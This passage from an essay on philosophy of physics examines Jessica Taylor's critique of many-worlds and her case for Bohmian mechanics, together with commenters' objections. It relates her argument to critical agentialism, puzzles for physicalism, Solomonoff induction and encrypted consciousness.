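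Taylor's condition therefore holds by an enormous margin for lamps and detectors. But physicists have no rule for finding the branches in any wave function without specifying in advance what to look for. Someone who expects a fundamental theory to contain its observable facts exactly will consider this a serious gap, and Bohm's theory does not have it.

### Copenhagen with histories

Another commenter preferred Copenhagen, as long as one reads it as a theory of what people can know, which gives probabilities for the values of physical quantities. The commenter suggested using consistent histories to apply this to the whole universe, which has no outside experimenter. A history is a list of values that certain quantities take at certain times. A set of histories is consistent if they do not interfere, and the Born rule then gives them probabilities that add up in the ordinary way.

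This answers Taylor's question, because a result is the fact that a quantity has a certain value. But the commenter granted that the picture is incomplete. The user decides which quantities take values and when, and many choices are consistent, even if the histories must be as detailed as possible. Defining branches poses much the same problem, and Riedel says that making the choice still requires human expertise in each case. A defender of Copenhagen can accept that, since the choice belongs to the person using the theory, but Taylor wanted the physics to account for the observation.

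### The costs of Bohm's answer

The same commenter objected that Bohm's theory is not relativistic and that nobody had coherently formulated it for fields of spin ½ or spin 1. (Electrons have spin ½ and photons have spin 1.)

The point about relativity is sound, because the guiding equation needs distant particles to share an instant. Arve notes that Maudlin made the theory well defined by dividing spacetime into a preferred series of instants, which openly violates relativity. Bell wrote in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave* that the theory "still needs advertising", but he was uneasy about relying on a preferred frame. Jackiw and Shimony (2001), in *The Depth and Breadth of John Bell's Physics*, quote his remark that an experimentally undetectable frame of this kind "seems an eccentric way to make a world".

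The claim about spin is mostly wrong. For particles with spin, a Bohmian divides the current by the density after summing both over the spin components:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{Q}_k}{dt} = \frac{\mathbf{j}_k}{\rho}$$

In the pilot-wave approach, the particles need only positions, and spin belongs to the wave function. Bell also extended the approach to spin-½ fields in *Beables for QFT*, where he replaced continuous space with a fine lattice and assumed that each lattice point has a definite number of particles such as electrons at every moment. The commenter could fairly say that this is a lattice model and not a finished relativistic theory. *Solving the measurement problem*, by Harvey Brown and David Wallace, mentions an argument by Saunders that the pilot-wave approach fails in relativistic field theory.

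The guiding law can also take other forms. The standard equation preserves the Born rule because the current **j** carries density at exactly the rate at which ρ changes. Adding a flow that circulates without piling up anywhere leaves this balance intact. The particles then follow different paths with the same statistics, so ordinary experiments cannot show which law is correct. If the added flow stays within each branch, the lamp is lit or dark as before, and only the unrecorded details of the configuration-history change. Simplicity favors the standard equation, but Yudkowsky also appealed to simplicity when he defended many-worlds.

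A more awkward case for Taylor is her starting sentence, that a photon passed through the apparatus. Arve recounts calculations by Englert and colleagues for a particle whose wave splits into two paths that later cross, with a very simple detector on each path. In Bohm's theory, the particle sometimes travels along one path while the detector on the other reacts. Bohm's defenders replied that such a simple detector can give a false reading. A detector becomes reliable as more of its parts become involved and cause decoherence. So a Bohmian who infers from a click that a particle passed through relies on the same process that many-worlds uses to define branches.

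Deutsch's charge that Bohm's theory is many-worlds in denial depends on the empty branches too. Antony Valentini replied in *De Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Theory* (2008) that the paths the particles do not take are only mathematics, and that treating them as real replaces Bohm's theory with a different one. Arve tries to avoid this objection by granting that only the particles are matter. He argues that the empty branches would still contain patterns that behave exactly as people do, including some that argue for Bohm. He calls these patterns ghosts and says that no observation could show a Bohmian that she is not one. She can answer that ghosts observe nothing, but that answer needs a bridge law, which Taylor had complained many-worlds lacked.

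*Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) points out that Deutsch's charge assumes many-worlds can already account for what people observe, which is far from a consensus view. Bohm's particles are superfluous if it can, but they may be what is missing if it can't. The charge therefore does little against Taylor's argument until someone answers her question about branches.

One commenter told Taylor that preferences do not make science, and that experiments on larger quantum systems would settle the question, probably by showing that none of the interpretations fits. The commenter offered odds of 10 to 1 that entangled states cannot differ in energy by more than about one Planck mass, roughly 22 micrograms. Such a limit would refute both many-worlds and Bohm's theory, since both apply the Schrödinger equation at every scale. Experiments were far from testing it in 2016, when Riedel cited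 interference with objects of about 10,000 protons and neutrons, some 10¹⁵ times lighter than the Planck mass.

Experiments could also distinguish the two theories. *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019) explains that Bohm's equations allow particle distributions that differ from the squared size of ψ, and Valentini (2024) therefore urges physicists to treat the theory as making its own predictions. A confirmed departure from the Born rule would be strong evidence for something like Bohm's particles, but every laboratory test so far has agreed with the rule.

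## How the argument relates to Taylor's critical agential philosophy

Taylor's objection to many-worlds grew out of critical agentialism, a wider philosophical project she had set out in earlier posts. She started with an agent that receives observations, thinks and acts. She then defined consequences in terms of what that agent can do and see, and physics in terms of those consequences. Most accounts of decision-making instead start with physics, use it to work out the consequences of each action, and then define an agent as something that chooses actions for their consequences. The word "critical" means that Taylor's whole account consists of conjectures, which people should try to refute.

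On this view, a hypothesis gets its precise meaning from what would falsify it for a particular agent. An agent can falsify "if the match is struck, it will light" by striking the match and seeing what happens, but this test isn't available to an agent who can't strike it. Claims about causes therefore refer to the agent's abilities.

In Taylor's example of a scientific law, a function f takes a whole number and returns "true" or "false". The agent has a computer terminal connected to f, and the hypothesis is that f returns "true" for every number. If that is wrong, the agent can refute it by typing in a number for which f returns "false" and reading the screen. But the test works only if the terminal really is connected to f, which Taylor called a "bridge condition". The agent also uses this condition to identify which function the hypothesis is about.

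Similarly, an experimenter who uses the lamp to test a claim about the wave function has to know how what she sees is connected to the wave function. The bridge law that Taylor found missing from many-worlds would specify this connection.

However, her account of meaning does not by itself favor Bohm. The claim "the lamp is lit in my branch" is simple to test, because seeing a dark lamp would falsify it. Bohm's exact particle paths are harder to test, since different guiding laws give the same statistics. Taylor allowed agents to believe in things they cannot falsify, but in her view such beliefs have a less exact meaning.

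### Physics from a standpoint

In "Puzzles for Physicalists", Taylor listed problems that she thought her approach handled better than physicalism, the view that everything real is physical or is fixed by the physical facts. One concerns indexical phrases such as "the dog over there". A physicalist may treat this phrase as shorthand for "the dog at these coordinates", which anyone could use anywhere. Taylor pointed out that in a large enough universe, a second Earth could have a dog at the same coordinates. People never make their descriptions long enough to rule this out, yet they still refer to dogs successfully, so reference can't depend on descriptions that are unique in the whole universe. She compared indexicals to the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself, even without an internet connection.

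Taylor applied the same reasoning to "the physical world". A physicist might explain the phrase as "whatever causes the results of experiments", but she has only the results that reached her, so she refers to the world from her own position in it. Taylor granted that the laws of physics may hold equally everywhere, but she did not think this made the contents of the world independent of a standpoint.

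Another puzzle concerns evidence. People believe physics because it predicts the results of experiments, which somebody has to observe. A physicalist therefore has to find observers in the physical description. It would be circular to use physics to justify defining observations as whatever a certain brain region processes, because observations were the reason to believe physics. Premise 1 of the quantum argument applies the same reasoning to one theory.

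Taylor also noted that people knew water long before they knew its formula. Before then, a chemist had to relate a familiar liquid that had no physical definition yet to several candidate formulas. An observation is in much the same position if nobody has worked out what it corresponds to in the wave function. Taylor claimed that thinking about these puzzles for long enough will destabilize many versions of physicalism, but not that the puzzles refute it.

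Several commenters objected that Taylor had shown something about reference but nothing about things themselves, just as a mountain doesn't depend on where a hiker must stand to point to it. Taylor replied in "The absurdity of un-referenceable entities". She took her critics to mean that the world might contain things nobody can refer to, and argued that this claim is self-defeating because anyone who makes it is referring to those things. People before modern science had no concept of gravitational lensing, but they could still have referred to "whatever people will know about in 500 years".

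Commenters objected that people can refer to a class, such as the real numbers, without being able to refer to each of its members. All possible names can be arranged in a single endless list, but no such list includes every real number, so almost all real numbers lack a name of their own. Taylor answered that mathematicians can define the real numbers as a group, whereas "the objective world" is supposed to refer to one thing.

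Her reply works against anyone who thinks we can't refer to the world as a whole, but the original objection doesn't require that. The hiker can refer to the mountain, and it is the same mountain for everyone. Taylor came close to granting this when a commenter asked about intelligent creatures in the Game of Life, a simple computer-generated world on a grid. They might decide that their own standpoint is fundamental, although an outsider could explain everything about them without it. Taylor replied that the creatures and the outsider would each have to start from their own standpoint, but could then build a shared model in which nobody is special.

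### Why a critic of physicalism asked for a physical fact

Two ideas from these posts reappear in the quantum argument. One is that facts must be about something, which extends her interest in reference to measurement results. The other is that an account of reality should allow for indexical information.

This confused a commenter, because Taylor rejected physicalism but seemed to allow only two options: a physical fact about a true configuration, or no fact at all. Taylor replied that she believed in physical facts but doubted that all facts are straightforwardly physical. Measurements of photons belong to physics on any ordinary view, so a physical theory has to explain them even if other kinds of fact exist. The commenter still thought the post made more sense as another puzzle for physicalists than as part of Taylor's own philosophy.

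The commenter's reading fits the argument well, because none of the five premises mentions an agent. Premise 3 is that if only the wave function is fundamental, the facts people know must be facts about it. A physicalist has to take this premise seriously, but a critical agentialist could reject it. If observations are basic, "the detector fired" can be a fact about what an agent observed, and how that fact relates to the wave function is a separate question. Maudlin and Barrett also required a theory to connect to its evidence, and neither needed to start from agents.

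Critical agentialism does give Taylor a reason to keep premise 1. Another commenter suggested that if the simplest physics conflicts with our theory of knowledge, we should change the theory of knowledge, perhaps to one without fundamental discrete facts. Taylor answered that she had thought in this direction and found it very difficult. Such a change is especially unattractive to someone who regards observations as what physics is supposed to explain.

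### Solomonoff induction

The commenter who raised the question about physicalism also thought that an agent-first view makes many-worlds acceptable, because it is more or less like Solomonoff induction. This is an idealized method of prediction that no real computer can carry out in full. One takes every computer program whose output begins with the observations so far, x, and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

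$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times as much weight. The method starts from one agent's stream of observations and includes a physical world only as part of a short program that reproduces the stream. The commenter expected this method to yield facts about the agent's location without any special addition to physics.

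Taylor accepted the framework for the sake of argument and drew the opposite conclusion. A program counts only if it outputs what the agent sees, in order, such as "lit, dark, dark". A program that only calculates the wave function doesn't output such a sequence. Taylor wanted a bridge law, and Bohm's theory, to fill this gap between the wave function and what the agent sees.

Taylor was right that the program needs more code. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which proposes a theory of induction for agents that are part of the world they predict, explains that such a program must include rules to get from a wave function to, say, a camera's pixel values. These rules make the hypothesis considerably longer.

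But a Bohmian program needs rules of this kind too, because a list of particle positions is not yet a camera image. Suppose a piece of code, R, locates the camera within a configuration of particles and returns "lit" or "dark". The Bohmian program consists of the Schrödinger equation, a randomly chosen starting configuration, the guiding equation and R. A rival program can do without the guiding equation. It uses the Born rule to calculate the probability that R returns "lit", picks a result at random using that probability, deletes the part of the wave function in which R returns the other result, and continues.

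Both programs use about the same number of random bits, roughly 1.5 for each lit lamp and 0.6 for each dark one if the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. The instruction to delete is also about as short as the guiding equation, so Solomonoff induction gives no clear reason to prefer Bohmian mechanics. The rival program looks most like the Copenhagen interpretation, since it follows one sequence of results and deletes the rest. A defender of many-worlds could say that the deletion only keeps track of where the agent is.

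Like Taylor, Müller starts from the observer. His *Law without law* (2020) tries to derive physics from the states of observers using algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind Solomonoff's method. He takes this approach partly because quantum theory seems to conflict with the idea that measurements simply reveal properties that objects already had. Particle positions in Bohm's theory are properties of that sort, so starting from the observer can lead away from Bohm's theory as well as toward it.

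Taylor's reasoning about observers later led her to many-worlds. In *A computational complexity argument for many worlds* (August 2024), she defended the claim that many branches contain observers. She explicitly set aside her earlier difficulty and assumed that some theory specifies the branches. She proposed that we should expect to find ourselves in a universe that would yield many observers per step of computing time if simulated.

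The argument depends on the widely accepted but unproved assumption that an ordinary computer needs vastly more time than a quantum computer for some problems. Simulating a universe like ours on an ordinary computer would therefore take an enormous amount of computation. If only one branch contained observers, say 10¹⁵ of them, the simulation would produce very few observers relative to the computation, whereas the ratio would be reasonable if every branch contained that many. A quantum computer would avoid this inefficiency, but Taylor thought ordinary computation was the better starting assumption because it is simpler to specify.

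Taylor was not confident in the conclusion and expected readers to dispute the assumption about computing time. Under that assumption, Bohm's theory also does badly, at least if only the true configuration contains observers, because the computer still has to calculate the entire wave function to move the particles.

### Is Bohm's true configuration indexical?

Taylor used "indexical" in the standard sense. Bohm's true configuration is not indexical in that sense, because "the true configuration" picks out the same arrangement of particles no matter who says it. Knowing the true configuration would also leave some indexical questions open. If the universe contained a second Earth exactly like ours, an experimenter who knew the position of every particle still couldn't tell which of two identical laboratories she was in.

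Taylor qualified her claim with "in a sense", and information that is indexical in many-worlds, such as whether the lamp is lit, does become an ordinary physical fact in Bohm's theory. But measurement results are then no longer indexical, which is nearly the opposite of making the indexical element part of fundamental reality.

The outcome is also strange for a critic of what Taylor called the "view from nowhere", a description of the world from no particular standpoint. Bohm's theory offers such a description, with one wave function and one history of the particles, all fixed from the start. Someone who thinks that every reference to the physical world begins from a standpoint might have preferred many-worlds, with its location tags.

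Bohm's determinism is less of a problem for Taylor. She argued that an agent can falsify "I will take action A" at any time by doing something else, but it cannot falsify the hypothesis that it runs on a deterministic computer in the same way. To defy the computer's output at step t, the agent would have to know that output in advance, and by the time it has simulated t steps, step t has already happened. Taylor concluded that if free will and determinism are compatible, it is because agents have limited knowledge. Bohm's theory also limits what agents can know, since under its assumption about the starting configuration, no observer can learn enough about the particles' positions to make better predictions than the Born rule.

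### Encrypted minds

In her October 2025 post "Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications", Taylor returned to the question of how physical states determine what somebody knows. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. Taylor assumed that a digital computer can run a conscious mind. Building on a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, she argued that the mind stays conscious if somebody encrypts the computation and keeps the key nearby. She argued that it should also stay conscious if the key is moved a light-year away or destroyed.

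The mind still knows what it believes, but someone who knew the computer's complete physical state could not work out those beliefs in a feasible amount of time if the encryption withstands every computer that physics allows. Taylor assumed that each physical state corresponds to exactly one mental state, so a function from physical states to mental states exists, but nobody can compute it efficiently. One option is to accept that minds can know things that even a complete account of reality does not efficiently determine. Taylor thought it more likely that reality has more computing power or more information than physics describes, and either would make strict physicalism false.

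A commenter objected that the same reasoning would apply to rainbows. Even someone who knew the full state of the air and the light might be unable to calculate efficiently how a rainbow looks to an observer, yet nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor replied that it was unclear whether rainbows are hard to compute in this way, but the same principles should explain both cases. The objection seems strong, because the length of a calculation limits what an outsider can find out but may not affect what the physical state determines.

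In both 2020 and 2025, Taylor looked for a function from physical states to what an observer knows, and was willing to add to reality when physics seemed insufficient. In 2020 she objected that the wave function doesn't determine a single answer about whether the lamp is lit. In 2025 she assumed that the physical state does determine what the mind believes, and objected only that this takes too long to compute.

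The 2025 function is also easier to reconcile with many-worlds, because its output can describe many minds at once. It could describe both the experimenter who sees a lit lamp and the one who sees a dark lamp. Taylor did not argue for Bohm's theory in this post, and the theory would not solve the problem, since knowing where every particle is would not make the encryption easier to break.
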